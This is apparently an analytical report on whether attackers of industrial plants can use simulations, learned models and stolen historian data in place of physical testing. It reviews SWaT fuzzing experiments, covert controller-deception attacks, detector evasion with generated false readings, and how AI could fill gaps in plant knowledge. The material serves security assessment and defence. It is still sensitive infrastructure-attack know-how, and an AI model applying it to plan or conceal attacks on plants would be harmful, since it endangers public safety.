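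Krotofil showed cavitation and its symptoms but did not report running the pump until it broke, so the demonstration did not establish how long the pump would last either. Testing one pump until it failed would give only one lifetime, and the target's pump might last longer or fail sooner depending on its age and the liquid it carries. Krotofil suggested that an attacker might find this out from a stolen damage report or the pump's specifications. A maintenance record of how similar pumps failed at the target site could well be more useful than testing a new pump on a bench.

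In the hardware experiments, vibration, pressure and temperature readings showed that something was wrong, and their pattern could show which valve's position an attacker had falsified. In one example, a false reading put the flow at about 53 gallons a minute, while the manufacturer's performance curve implied only 21 or 22 at the measured pressure. An attacker who forged one reading would therefore have to make it agree with the others. Small, cheap pumps usually lack these sensors, so the same attack could go unnoticed for longer.

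The rig cost $50,000, weighed 276 kilograms and needed a pump manufacturer's help, though Krotofil described it as very simple. Finding faults in it took hours and sometimes weeks. Krotofil expected such attacks to remain "boutique" for the near future because they need so much coordination and depend on feedback that is hard to get.

### A simulated chemical plant

The pump experiment grew out of a plan that had failed in simulation. *Rocking the pocket book* (Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues, 2015) used a detailed simulation of a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. The attacker in this scenario wanted the plant to lose money for a long time without anyone suspecting an intrusion. A competitor or an extortionist might want the same, and it did not require breaking anything.

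One scenario was to ruin the plant's catalyst. Krotofil later explained that it failed because even an attacker who suppressed the first alarms could not stop the disturbance from travelling through the pipes and setting off more alarms downstream.

A physical copy of the reactor alone would probably have missed this, because the later alarms came from other parts of the plant. Someone with a limited budget may therefore learn more about interactions from a rough simulation of the whole plant than from an exact replica of one unit. But a simulation can reveal only the interactions built into it. Leaving out a protection or a connection to another unit will usually make an attack look easier than it is. For example, bursting the heated tank would look easier in a simulation without the relief valve.

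Krotofil's team did not try the results on a real vinyl acetate plant, so the experiment does not show how well they would have transferred. The researchers acknowledged that, even with the target's own diagrams, nobody could predict a disturbance's travel time along a pipe accurately enough for some attacks. An attacker would have to measure it on the running plant, which the researchers thought would give defenders a good opportunity to notice.

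### Models learned from a water plant's records

The vinyl acetate simulation used equations that chemical engineers had written. In *Learning-Guided Network Fuzzing for Testing Cyber-Physical System Defences*, Chen, Poskitt and colleagues (2019) instead had a computer learn the behaviour of two plants from their data historians. They wanted to generate attacks for testing defences without needing an expert to devise each one.

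Both plants are testbeds in Singapore. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) purifies about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, each with its own PLC, and has 42 sensors and actuators. Water Distribution (WADI) imitates a city's supply network, with two large tanks, two raised reservoirs and six tanks that represent customers. The plants' data historians recorded every sensor and actuator once a second during runs without attacks or faults, which lasted seven days at SWaT and fourteen at WADI. The researchers trained their models on four days of the SWaT data and six of the WADI data, and checked the predictions on the rest.

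In this experiment, the researchers reached 27 different unsafe states on two real testbeds: thirteen abnormal flows in pipes, six cuts to a single customer's supply, four overflowing tanks, three tanks running too low, and one abnormal pressure. Cary and Cebul's 2020 brief made the experiment well known in policy circles, but wrongly reported that the researchers had found 27 attacks that made a simulated tank overflow, and that further testing showed these attacks would transfer to the testbed.

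The researchers' program read the plant's current state, used the model to choose commands that should push one sensor towards its limit, and sent them. If the plant stopped moving in the right direction, the program searched again. Every attempt therefore used live readings to correct the model's mistakes. The researchers did not work out complete attacks in software and then carry them to the plant, which matters for whether a model can replace a replica.

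For this reason, the paper does not give the share of attacks that transferred from model to plant. The nearest figure is that the program reached 27 of the 32 unsafe states in the published results (84 per cent). This slightly overstates its success, because the researchers left out some sensors they could not attack, including one with a hardware fault.

The five failures all involved tank levels. Counting the results by type shows a clear split:

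| Target | Reached | Attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, pressure or one customer's supply | 20 | 20 |
| Tank too full or too empty | 7 | 12 |

The program reached each of the 20 fast targets in a median of about 20 seconds or less, but it took five to fifteen minutes on the tanks, when it succeeded. Chen and colleagues suggested that the records might have held too little relevant data about the tanks it failed to push over the limit, a problem that more computing power would not solve.

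Most of the models' predictions were for only one second ahead. The neural network's predictions were 97 per cent accurate for both testbeds, counting a prediction as correct if it was within 5 per cent of the true value. A simpler statistical method scored 94 per cent on SWaT and 97 per cent on WADI. In a tank that takes at least 333 seconds to overflow, the water rises each second by an average of no more than 0.3 per cent of the distance to the overflow point, so a model that predicted no change would nearly always have been right about that tank. The published scores don't measure whether a model stays accurate for the more than five minutes such an overflow takes, with each error feeding into the next prediction, which an attacker would need in order to rehearse it without access to the plant.

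The researchers tested whether the model was necessary. They sent ten random combinations of commands to the plant and held each for 20 minutes. Across the two testbeds, these produced nine of the 27 unsafe states. The random commands never cut off one customer while the other five kept their water, which the guided program did in about 15 seconds. The model evidently helped, especially with precise effects. However, the guided program could also change its commands when they stopped working, while the random commands stayed fixed. Some of its advantage may have come from monitoring the plant rather than from the model, and the experiment does not separate the two.

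An "unsafe" state was also much milder than damage, since it meant that a reading had left the manufacturer's safe range. The researchers ran most combinations of target and method ten times and returned the testbed to normal operation after each run, which they could hardly have done if the runs had been breaking pumps or bursting pipes.

*Active Fuzzing for Testing and Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the same group's next project, which involved more experimenting on the plant. A program learned how individual parts of network messages affected SWaT, without information about how the messages were encoded. With this method, an attacker needs less technical knowledge, but access to the running process becomes more important.

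### Protections and detection

According to the 2020 paper, SWaT has alarms for readings outside their limits and checks on the commands that its PLCs exchange. In the 2019 experiment, Chen's team assumed an attacker who could read every sensor, block the PLCs' own commands and send others directly to the valves and pumps. Such an attacker has already overcome most of the digital safeguards. Cary and Cebul point out that SWaT also lacks the mechanical protections of a real site, which might have prevented harm. It has no overflow pipe or float switch, which a real waterworks might have.

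The team tested its program against Water Defense, a monitoring system that raises an alert when readings contradict one another. With all the checks active, the program never reached an unsafe state undetected, but it did so twice when the researchers left on only the checks based on the physics of the process. This is good evidence that a model that predicts how a plant behaves can still fail to predict what the plant's monitoring will detect. Water Defense was the only detection method they tested, and engineers had derived its rules specifically for SWaT.

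Cary and Cebul also describe a 2017 experiment in which Cheng Feng and colleagues used one neural network to generate false sensor readings and a second, standing in for the plant's intrusion detection system, to try to detect them. After training, the false readings did not trigger the real detection system. In a water treatment testbed, the false readings changed the water quality, and in a gas pipeline testbed, they caused the controller to raise the pressure above the safe limit.

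If this summary is accurate, deceiving the model of the detector was good preparation for deceiving the detector itself, though Cary and Cebul's mistake about the 2019 experiment is a reason for some caution. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that the method had limits. A more sensitive detector might have caught the false readings, and small deceptions would not be enough to cause harm in a plant that normally runs far from its safety limits. The attack also worked through one controller at a time, and it had to deceive only an automated detector, not a person who might have heard a relief valve open.

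An attacker may need less knowledge to control a protective device than to predict the result. Weiss describes a 2016 demonstration by the security company Mission Secure, whose team knew little about power grids or protective relays. The team bought a modern relay and soon had complete control of it, including the ability to stop it from tripping. But to make the attack scenarios credible, the company brought in a substation manager who knew how utilities use such relays.

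### Digital twins since 2025

The models of 2017 and 2019 are now outdated. Chen and colleagues spent about two days training each neural network on a gaming graphics card, and far more powerful methods have since become routine. SWaT is still a standard test case, and recent researchers have mostly used learned models to protect it. They often call such a model a digital twin, meaning a software counterpart of a particular physical system.

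In *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems*, Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025) tried to learn which changes in a plant cause which others, so that their twin could estimate the effect of an intervention. That is closer to what a rehearsal requires than recognising unusual readings. They evaluated the twin on recorded data from SWaT, WADI and a third testbed, and reported 90.8 per cent compliance with physical constraints. A detector can tolerate some violations of those constraints if it still separates normal from abnormal readings, but someone planning precise damage would need to know where the violations occur.

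A year later, in *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) used a learned twin of SWaT for a more demanding task. Their defence keeps changing the network so that intruders cannot map it, and uses the twin to block any change that would make the plant unsafe. The defence cut the success of intruders' scans by 85 per cent and caused no safety violations in 50 runs, compared with five for the closest competing method. The lack of violations is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. The twin was also used only to check the defenders' own changes to the network, which is a narrower task than predicting how the plant would respond to someone trying to harm it.

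*Closing the Applied Cybersecurity Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) tests whether what a model learns about one water network applies to another. It trains models on one of two invented networks and tests them on the other, with a third, more detailed network held back as a further check. This test is harder than the 2019 experiment because the model has no records from the network it is tested on, but easier because all three networks are simulated and have no worn pumps or mislabelled valves. Success would show that a model can generalise between simulations, but not whether it can generalise to a real plant.

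*Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) explains why many researchers accept a simulated process. Its testbed is for studying how intruders move through an industrial company's network, and a digital twin of the process is good enough for that. The paper still calls real equipment the best source of data for detecting attacks from operational readings.

### What carried over to real equipment

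| | Tests on real equipment | Transfer from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Tool runs without a crash | Mission Secure controlled a relay that it had bought | Untested, since the learned models contained no controller software |
| Process responds as expected | Chen's team reached 27 of 32 unsafe states | Good for fast effects and weaker for tank levels, always with live correction |
| Equipment suffers damage | Idaho wrecked a generator | Calculation gives the stress but not what breaks |
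| Protections fail | Aurora ran without an effective synchronism check, and SWaT has no mechanical protections | Almost no evidence |
| Operators fail to notice | Water Defense caught Chen's program when fully active | Feng's false readings deceived one automatic detector, but nobody tested a control-room crew |

The best evidence for simulation is in the second row, but that result depends on the live correction. A better test would fix the plan in advance, run it once on a plant the planners could not watch, and compare the result with the prediction. None of the experiments described here did that, so for now the 2019 results are better evidence that a learned model helps an attacker who is already inside a plant than that it removes the need to practise on one.

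Modelling a testbed is also easier than modelling most real plants. SWaT's records covered a week of normal operation, and the researchers knew the data were genuine and complete. They could also return the plant to normal after every attempt. An outsider would first have to steal the records and make sense of them.

A large city's waterworks treats thousands of times as much water as SWaT, in far bigger tanks and with many more connections between its parts. The 2019 models were already weakest on slow effects, and large tanks generally take longer to fill. Chen and colleagues warned that their results might not scale up, and said this was difficult to check because cities keep the details of their plants confidential.

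## What a plant's recorded data can and cannot reveal

Control engineers have for decades fitted mathematical models to a process's recorded inputs and outputs, mainly to tune controllers. They call this system identification. An intruder who copied a plant's historian could use the same methods, but would face the same problems with the data that engineers do.

### Fitting a model to records

An engineer starts with a model that contains unknown numbers, called parameters, and adjusts them until the model's predictions come as close as possible to the record. For the heated tank, the input is the heater's power *P*, the output is the temperature *T*, and the unknown is *k*, the number for how readily the tank loses heat. If the historian stores a reading every Δ*t* seconds, the energy balance predicts each reading from the one before:

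$$\hat T_{t+1} = T_t + \frac{\Delta t}{m\,c}\,\bigl(P_t - k\,(T_t - T_{room})\bigr)$$

Software then tries different values of *k* and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors:

$$V(k) = \sum_t \bigl(T_{t+1} - \hat T_{t+1}\bigr)^2$$

Suppose the heater was off for an hour in a room at 20 °C, and the full tank cooled from 60 °C to 58.3 °C. Only a *k* of about 50 watts per degree reproduces that drop. With that value, the engineer can estimate how far the tank will cool over a weekend without examining its insulation.

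A model doesn't have to start from physics. It can be a neural network, like those that Chen's team trained on the Singapore water testbeds. A network's parameters have no physical meaning, but training also adjusts them to reduce prediction errors. With either kind of model, a small error shows only that the model works in conditions like those in the record. Engineers usually hold back some data to check the fit, which exposes a model that has memorised noise. But held-back data from the same ordinary weeks can't show how the model would perform in unusual conditions.

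### Steady running contains little information

Suppose the tank's level gauge has failed, so the mass of water *m* is unknown too. The factory has replaced its on-off heater control with a smoother one, which holds the water at exactly 60 °C with a constant 2 kilowatts. Because the temperature never changes, the left side of the energy balance is zero and *m* drops out of the equation. A year of such records would be enough to calculate *k* (2,000 watts divided by 40 degrees) but not *m*. Yet *m* determines how soon a stuck heater would bring the water to the 85 °C cut-out.

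Control engineers call the variation that a fit requires persistent excitation. To define it, they collect *n* successive inputs in a list, φ. The input varies enough to determine *n* parameters if the average of φφᵀ over a long record is positive definite:

$$\overline{\phi_t\,\phi_t^{T}} \succ 0, \qquad \phi_t = (u_{t-1},\, u_{t-2},\, \dots,\, u_{t-n})^{T}$$

This means no weighted sum of the *n* inputs stays at zero throughout the record. A constant input fails for any *n* above one, because each value minus the previous one is zero. A constant input can therefore determine only one parameter, which is why the steady tank gave *k* but not *m*. A single sine wave can determine two parameters.

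*Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a set of guidelines for analysing process data, therefore advises engineers to remove long steady stretches before fitting a model of how a process changes over time. Although smooth control makes a better product, the tank's old on-off control would have left more informative records, because each switch made the temperature rise or fall a little and so gave some information about *m*.

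*Data Mining of Historic Data for Process Identification* (Peretzki, Isaksson and colleagues, 2011) introduced a program that searches a plant's archive for usable stretches of data. In 2015 the same four researchers published results from running an improved version on 37 months of records from a chemical plant. The archive covered 195 control loops, with four readings a minute and about 1.15 billion samples in total.

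The program looked for a change in the input, then for a response in the output. It then checked that the data allowed a reliable calculation and that knowing the input improved the prediction of the output. About 1.45 per cent of the samples passed, an average of some 16 days per loop out of more than three years. These days were spread unevenly among the loops. Flow loops supplied many of the usable stretches because their set points changed often, while most loops under automatic control ran steadily.

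Sixteen days of good data may be plenty for a simple loop. The program found every stretch when the plant's engineers were known to have experimented on the process, along with many others, and models built from its selections closely resembled those from the experiments. So a thief with a good archive could probably get decent models of many individual loops. But the researchers wanted to tune controllers, so they looked for simple linear models of one loop at a time. Such models do not show how a disturbance travels from one part of a plant to the next. One of the attacks on the simulated vinyl acetate plant failed because a disturbance spread this way.

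Short stretches of data have some value even when none is sufficient alone. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017) shows how to fit one model to several separate records, and *Data selection for system identification (DS4SID) from logged process records* offers another way to choose records for plants where experiments might harm production. Combining records helps most when they contain different kinds of change, because ten recordings of the same small adjustment mainly average out the noise.

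### Feedback can reverse cause and effect

A controller reacts to the process it controls, so its commands are both a cause and an effect of the readings. Let *y* be the temperature's deviation from the set point, *u* the extra heater power, *G* the heater's effect on the temperature, *v* a disturbance such as a cold draught, and *K* the strength of the controller's reaction. In the simplest case,

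$$y = G\,u + v, \qquad u = -K\,y$$

The second equation means that *y* = −*u*/*K* at every moment in the record, whatever the value of *G*. Someone who fits temperature to heater power will therefore recover the inverse of the controller's rule. With *k* at 50 watts per degree, a constant extra kilowatt would eventually make the water 20 °C warmer. But if the controller adds one kilowatt for every 0.1 °C that the water cools, the fit will make it look as if an extra kilowatt cools the water by 0.1 °C.

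The relation no longer holds when somebody changes the set point, because the heater then responds to something other than the draught. In theory, there are other exceptions, for example when the controller switches between settings or is complex enough compared with the process. But the team that searched the chemical plant's archive reported that, in its experience, records with a constant set point very rarely led to useful models, even very simple ones, so the program ignored those records.

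Outside disturbances can mislead an analyst even when there is no feedback. In one stretch of the archive, a temperature varied considerably while the input hardly moved. The data passed the program's numerical checks, but the program rejected the stretch because the input did not help to predict the temperature. With a less careful fit, an analyst would have attributed the variation to a valve or heater when it came from elsewhere.

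An intruder with access to the running plant could disturb the process to create the variation missing from its recorded data. But disturbing a process to learn about it faster also makes detection more likely, as Phillips, Mehrpouyan and colleagues note in *A Covert System Identification Attack on Constant Setpoint Control Systems* (2020).

### What the historian discards

Many data historians do not keep every reading. A common compression method stores a new point only when the readings depart from a straight line by more than a set tolerance. When someone later retrieves the data, the historian joins the stored points with straight lines, so the result looks like a complete record with a value for every moment.

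Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, compressed three uncompressed flow records from BP by different factors. Each record was nearly three hours long, with a reading every ten seconds. Compression changed both the average and the variance. At a factor of 10, where the archive takes a tenth of the original space, it also removed some of the swings from a flow that oscillated regularly, because the straight lines that replaced the readings were, on average, longer than half a swing.

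The storage software can also make linear behaviour look nonlinear, a subtler effect that may be worse for someone building a model. Two of the three flows passed a test for linear behaviour in their original form and at factors of 2 and 3, but both failed at a factor of 4. An analyst could easily mistake this nonlinearity for a property of the plant and choose the wrong kind of model.

Thornhill and her co-authors proposed a rule of thumb that data with a compression factor of 3 or less may be used with caution. They examined an archive from Celanese Canada, a chemical company. Of its 21 measurements, only five met the rule, eleven had factors above 10, and the highest factor was 93.8. The true factors were probably all higher. An analyst can detect the compression from the straight segments, but cannot undo it, because the historian has already deleted the original readings.

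The rule rests on three short records, so a factor of 3 is a rough guide. Storage has become much cheaper since 2004. The researchers who searched the chemical plant's archive described uncompressed storage as common by 2015, but a Control Global columnist complained that engineers still accepted ten-second sampling and compression out of habit, so an assessor would have to check each plant's settings. A historian that keeps everything is more useful to the plant's engineers and to anyone who steals a copy, so its owner has more reason to protect it.

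### A tank outside its usual range

Even complete and varied records cover only the conditions that occurred. A standard textbook example is a tank with water flowing in at the top and draining through a hole at the bottom. In convenient units, its level *h* depends on the inflow *q* as follows:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = q - 0.1\sqrt{h}$$

The tank normally sits at *h* = 1 with *q* = 0.1, where inflow and outflow balance. Suppose an analyst has records of small variations around that point and fits a straight-line model to them. Near *h* = 1, the outflow increases by 0.05 for each unit of level, so the model is

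$$\frac{d(\Delta h)}{dt} = \Delta q - 0.05\,\Delta h$$

Here Δ*h* and Δ*q* are the departures from normal. When the level settles, the left side is zero and Δ*h* = 20 Δ*q*. If the inflow increases by 10 per cent, the model predicts a rise of 0.20. The true rise is 0.21, so an engineer checking the model on ordinary data would be satisfied. If the inflow doubles, the model predicts a level of 3, but the true level is 4.

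The plant could also have a cut-off switch that stops the inflow when the water reaches a level of 2. If the switch has never operated, it appears in neither the data nor the model.

| Change in inflow | Level predicted by the straight-line model | Level from the tank equation | What happens with the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent more | 1.20 | 1.21 | Settles at 1.21 |
| 50 per cent more | 2.00 | 2.25 | Inflow stops at 2 |
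| Doubled | 3.00 | 4.00 | Inflow stops at 2 |

Leaving out the switch matters more than getting the curve wrong. If time is in minutes and the inflow doubles, the true level reaches 2 after about 13.1 minutes, and the straight-line model predicts 13.9. That 6 per cent error would be good enough for many purposes. But someone relying on the model would expect the tank to keep filling, when the switch would actually stop the inflow.

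More records of normal running would not help. If the level has never exceeded 1.1, the readings are equally consistent with a switch at 1.5, 2 or 3, or with no switch at all. A safety system leaves a record when it trips, but that may happen only once or twice in several years. A well-run plant may have no trips on record, so its data are least informative about the equipment that an attacker would have to defeat to cause damage.

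A small change in operating conditions can alter how a real process behaves. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) describes an oil well for which the modellers had only historical data, most of it from steady running. They fitted a model to a period when the pressure at the bottom of the well was roughly 75 to 80 kilograms-force per square centimetre. Right afterwards, the well spent 34 days around 85, only about a tenth above the earlier typical pressure, and its steady behaviour there was quite different.

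The modellers could improve on this because the archive also contained long steady periods at many other pressures. Averages from these periods, used alongside the short dynamic record, showed where the process settles in different conditions. Steady data can therefore help establish the shape of a curve, even though they show almost nothing about how fast the process responds. *Data Quality Over Quantity* similarly suggests that a refinery may need several linear models for its different operating states. Both remedies require the plant to have operated in those states.

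### Hiding a change from the controller

An attacker may want a model to hide an attack as well as to predict its effects. Stuxnet replayed old readings to the control room, but a replay stops matching the plant once the operators change something. Smith (2011), in *A decoupled feedback structure for covertly appropriating networked control systems*, analysed a deception in which the false readings would respond correctly to the controller's commands.

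The mathematical result depends on strong assumptions. The attacker must read and alter both the sensor readings and the actuator commands. The plant must be linear, so that twice the change in input gives twice the response, and its behaviour must not change over time. The attacker also needs an exact model of how the plant responds to its controls, but not a model of the controller. Under these conditions, the controller receives the same signals as it would without an attack, so no analysis of those signals can detect the attack.

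Smith illustrated this with a simulation of two irrigation canals. The attacker lowered the water level in the first canal by 10 centimetres while its readings stayed close to normal. The largest visible effect was a 3-centimetre deviation in the second canal's readings, which lasted ten minutes. Smith expected ordinary noise and small disturbances to mask it.

If the model is inexact, some of the manipulation shows up in the readings, and larger manipulations show up more. In the textbook tank, the straight-line model is off by 0.01 units when inflow changes by 10 per cent but by a full unit when inflow doubles, so it would be far more useful for hiding a small change than a large one. This is a problem for an attacker who wants to break something, because damage usually requires pushing the plant outside the range where the model is accurate.

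Smith suggested that the model's error should be smaller than the error the controller was designed to tolerate, and left the precise limit to future work. Some control systems tolerate large errors, but that tolerance is meant to keep the process under control, and an alarm that compares readings with predictions might detect a much smaller discrepancy. A later article, *Covert misappropriation of networked control systems* (2015), refers to an attacker with "some plant knowledge", which understates what perfect concealment requires.

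How easily operators can detect an attack also depends on how well they know their own plant. In their review of the field, *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that most research assumes perfect knowledge on both sides. This is unrealistic but useful for studying the worst case. If the attacker has only an approximate model and the operators have an accurate one, the operators can easily detect the attack. If the operators' model is also poor, they may blame it for the odd readings. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) studies how model error and measurement noise affect both sides, using a water plant with simpler equations than those of the Singapore testbeds. The simpler equations make these effects easier to analyse, but a real plant would add other errors.

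Smith assumed the attacker already had a model of the plant. *Covert Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (de Sá, Carmo and Machado, 2016) proposed obtaining one by passive identification, which means estimating the model from intercepted signals without disturbing the plant. In simulations, this gave an attacker enough knowledge to cause small, controlled changes in a process. The simulated systems were linear, and the researchers did not test the method on a real plant. As with any fit to routine data, the attacker also has to wait for something informative to happen.

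The three researchers distinguished between hiding an attack from monitoring software and hiding it from people. Smith's theory covers only the signals that reach the controller. Anyone walking along the first canal could have seen that the water was 10 centimetres lower than the screen showed. The researchers also warned that an attacker with an inaccurate model might stop the process by accident and expose the operation, much as Triton's operators did in a different way. A table in their paper lists "experiments in a real system" as the source of the knowledge behind Stuxnet, but this label adds no evidence to the accounts of centrifuge tests.

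Defenders can try to make each assumption false. Smith concluded that communication links, sensors and actuators need protection, since the perfect deception fails if the attacker misses even one relevant measurement. An additional level sensor on separate wiring, like the one on the two-tank testbed that Green's team studied, could be enough to defeat it. Defenders can also watermark the readings. In the version that Anand and colleagues describe, equipment at the sensor alters the readings in a way the attacker does not know, and equipment at the controller reverses the alteration, which distorts any false readings inserted in between.

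Other defences target the attacker's model of the plant. In *A controller design for mitigation of passive system identification attacks*, de Sá, Carmo and Machado (2018) proposed a controller meant to make their earlier method less effective. *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026) examines whether defenders could notice an attacker acquiring the model on a type of industrial network with strict timing.

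Purdue University (2021) announced a defence that hides one-time signals in a system's background noise. The university says the defence immediately detects false data, even from an attacker with "a perfect duplicate of a system's model". This seems to contradict Smith's result, but both can be true if the hidden signals pass through a channel the attacker does not control, or depend on a secret the duplicate does not contain. A university's announcement is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knew about it and had time to study it.

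### What better AI could add

The program that searched three years of the chemical plant's records took 168 minutes on a standard desktop computer, so a faster search would save an attacker little time. AI could save more time on the later steps, such as working out which label belongs to which valve, choosing a form of model for each of several hundred loops, and checking the results against one another.

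It could also use information from outside the records. Between levels of 0.9 and 1.1, the outflow of the textbook tank differs from a straight line by less than 0.2 per cent, which is probably too small for ordinary flow meters to detect. But anyone who knows that water drains from a hole at a rate proportional to the square root of its depth can choose the right curve. Fitted to the same narrow range of data, that curve correctly predicts a level of 4 when the inflow doubles. A system that knows a lot of physics and engineering can therefore extrapolate much better than one that learns only from readings.

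The square-root model still omits the switch, and no physical law requires one at level 2. But a wiring diagram, a list of alarm settings or an operator's manual might show it. An AI system that reads thousands of such pages and connects them to the plant's recorded data could fill gaps that neither source would fill alone.

| Gap in the records | Where else the answer might be |
|---|---|
| How fast a steadily heated tank would warm up | The tank's dimensions and its usual water level |
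| The shape of a curve outside the normal range | Physics, or data from similar equipment |
| The level at which a cut-off acts | A current list of settings |
| Readings that the historian discarded | A separate uncompressed copy, if one exists |
| Whether an old relief valve still opens | A recent inspection report |
| A sensor that a technician bypassed without recording it | Possibly nowhere except the plant |

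These answers are only as accurate as the documents. A list of settings may be years out of date, and a model that uses an outdated value may be more misleading than one that leaves the setting blank.

Some questions will have no answer in any source that the attacker holds. Let *D* stand for all the records and documents, and let *A* and *B* be two possible plants, one with a working relief valve and one with a valve that has rusted shut. If both would have produced exactly the same *D*, Bayes' rule gives

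$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The evidence does not change the odds, however capable the method of analysis. A system with more background information, such as how often valves of that type and age fail, can start from better odds, but it cannot determine which plant it is dealing with.

Suppose general knowledge gives an attacker a 95 per cent chance of guessing each hidden fact correctly. A plan that depends on one such fact will usually work, but if it depends on ten independent ones, the chance that all ten guesses are right is about 60 per cent. An attacker with many possible targets might accept those odds. One who has a single target and wants to remain hidden would have more reason to look for the missing facts at the plant, or to test a physical copy if the uncertainty is about a type of equipment rather than the condition of one valve.

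## How closely generic and plant-specific simulators match real plants

Engineers have simulated industrial plants for decades to train operators and test controls. They have complete drawings, test results and colleagues who can explain an odd reading. Where their simulators still differ from the plant, an intruder using the same kind of software with less information would usually build a less accurate one.

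### From public benchmarks to digital twins

The easiest models to obtain do not represent any existing plant. Researchers have used one of them, the Tennessee Eastman process, since the early 1990s. It is named after the chemical company that supplied it. Its reactor runs four heat-producing reactions at once, two more vessels separate the products, and unreacted material flows back to the reactor. *Features of Linear Models that May Compromise Model-Based, Plant-Wide Control Techniques* (2022) explains that the company based the model on a real process but changed some details to protect its secrets. Outsiders therefore cannot check the simulation against the original. The vinyl acetate simulation in which Krotofil's team tried its attacks is a similar public benchmark.

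Benchmarks like these show how a class of plant behaves. The Tennessee Eastman process is unstable without its controllers, and recycled material spreads disturbances from one unit to the others. *Advantages of OKID-ERA Identification in Control Systems* (2022) adds that the process is chaotic, meaning tiny differences in the starting conditions can grow into large ones. Even with the right equations, a simulation of such a process might correctly predict a shutdown but get the timing wrong.

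A bigger simulation is not necessarily more realistic. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) combined ten copies of the Tennessee Eastman simulator into one 300-variable system to test ways of spotting faults. That is a hard test for a statistical method, but the system repeats one simulated plant, while the units on a real site differ in age, make and repair history.

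Software companies sell generic libraries of ready-made pumps, boilers and valves, which engineers assemble into a model of a typical plant. IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plant Simulators* (2021), a guide from the UN's nuclear agency, describes desktop simulators that teach the basic principles of each main reactor design. To make a model specific to one plant, engineers replace the typical values with that plant's dimensions, control logic and settings, then tune the remaining values to match measurements. A nuclear site's full-scope simulator also copies the control room. A digital twin continues to receive readings from the plant after the model is built.

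| | Physics | Assumptions | Information from the site | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Reactions, heat and mass balances | Equipment, layout and controls | None | Other published results |
| Generic vendor model | The same, for a type of plant | Typical sizes, equipment curves and settings | None, or a few design figures | Design calculations and expert judgement |
| Simulator tuned to one plant | The same, with the plant's dimensions | Behaviour that nobody has measured | Drawings, control logic, settings and test records | Plant measurements, with expert judgement for accidents |
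| Digital twin | The same, or a model learned from data | That the sensors are right | All of the above, plus live readings | Repeated comparison with the plant |

### Errors in steady running and in upsets

The nuclear industry has written unusually detailed rules for simulators. The American Nuclear Society's draft standard *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training* (1980) required critical values, such as reactor power and steam pressure, to be within 2 per cent of the plant's in steady running. Other displayed values could be off by 10 per cent, or by more if that did not detract from training. These allowances were percentages of full-power values, so at quarter load an error of 2 per cent of full flow would be 8 per cent of the actual flow. The figures show early practice, and the standard has since been through several editions. The current one is ANSI's *Nuclear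 Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018).

For upsets, the draft set no percentage but required testers to check that readings moved in the right direction and by the expected amount, that nothing violated the laws of physics, and that the simulator set off the same alarms and shutdowns as the plant would.

Models of other plants have achieved similar accuracy in moderate conditions. A model of a 500-megawatt coal-fired power station had errors below 5 per cent between 70 per cent load and full load. A model of a carbon-capture pilot plant stayed accurate while conditions were changing. In two tests in which operators deliberately changed how the plant ran, the model's average errors in the amount of carbon dioxide captured were 0.3 and 2.8 per cent. But these planned changes were much milder than a jammed valve or a failed pump. *Dynamic Process Model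 Validation and Control of the Amine Plant* (2017), which covers a carbon-capture plant at Mongstad in Norway, found that the plant responds more slowly at low load, so its response time at full load is a poor guide to its response time at other loads.

A model can match a plant's steady readings and still badly mispredict an upset. The heated tank's steady records, for example, did not show how much water it held. If the heater stuck on, a model that assumed 500 litres instead of the actual 1,000 would predict that the water would reach the 85 °C cut-out in about 50 minutes rather than about 100.

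Steady readings are often the easiest to check a simulator against. GE Steam Power, which makes boilers and turbines, calibrated a model of a power plant at four load levels, from full load down to a quarter, using its own steady-state calculations as the reference. Those calculations draw on long experience of building such plants, but agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with measurements from a particular power station. Hübel and Windahl compared a model of nearly 11,000 equations with plant measurements, using 47 reliable measurement points. Because physics ties most of the equations together, those points check more of the model than their number suggests, but errors inside the model can cancel out before they reach a sensor.

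For serious accidents, there may be no plant measurements to check a simulator against. An official at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, acknowledged that detailed comparisons deep in a plant's emergency procedures are difficult and may not be warranted. Where neither plant data nor predictions exist, the NRC expects experts to confirm at least that key readings move in the expected direction and that the right alarms and automatic actions occur. The NRC's rule on operator examinations requires simulators to respond realistically only to conditions "to which the simulator has been designed to respond".

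That is a sensible standard for training, because operators mainly have to recognise an accident and follow the right procedure. Someone trying to break a particular machine would need to know how far the pressure rises and for how long. Under those conditions, even a simulator built with the plant's full cooperation may depend on what experts expect to happen.

Within normal limits, though, engineers trust simulators enough to rehearse on them. The IAEA guide describes crews practising a start-up shortly before the real one and testing ways to recover from an unexpected failure. Plants can also test a new digital control system on the simulator before installing it. This is probably the best evidence that simulation can replace some physical trials. But the IAEA expects such testing to reduce the number of changes during commissioning, when engineers try the system on the plant itself, and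 does not suggest skipping that stage. The crews also have an easier task than an attacker, because they want to keep the plant within its limits and can stop if it does something unexpected.

### Keeping up with a changing plant

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its operators had trained on a vendor's simulator that differed significantly from their own control room, and the IAEA lists this among the causes, along with equipment faults, design problems and human error. The NRC's *Task I.A.4*, a record of the improvements that followed, reports that existing simulators proved unacceptable except at near-normal conditions. Faster computers have since removed much of that limitation, but simulators still need information about the site, and almost every nuclear site now has a simulator of its own plant.

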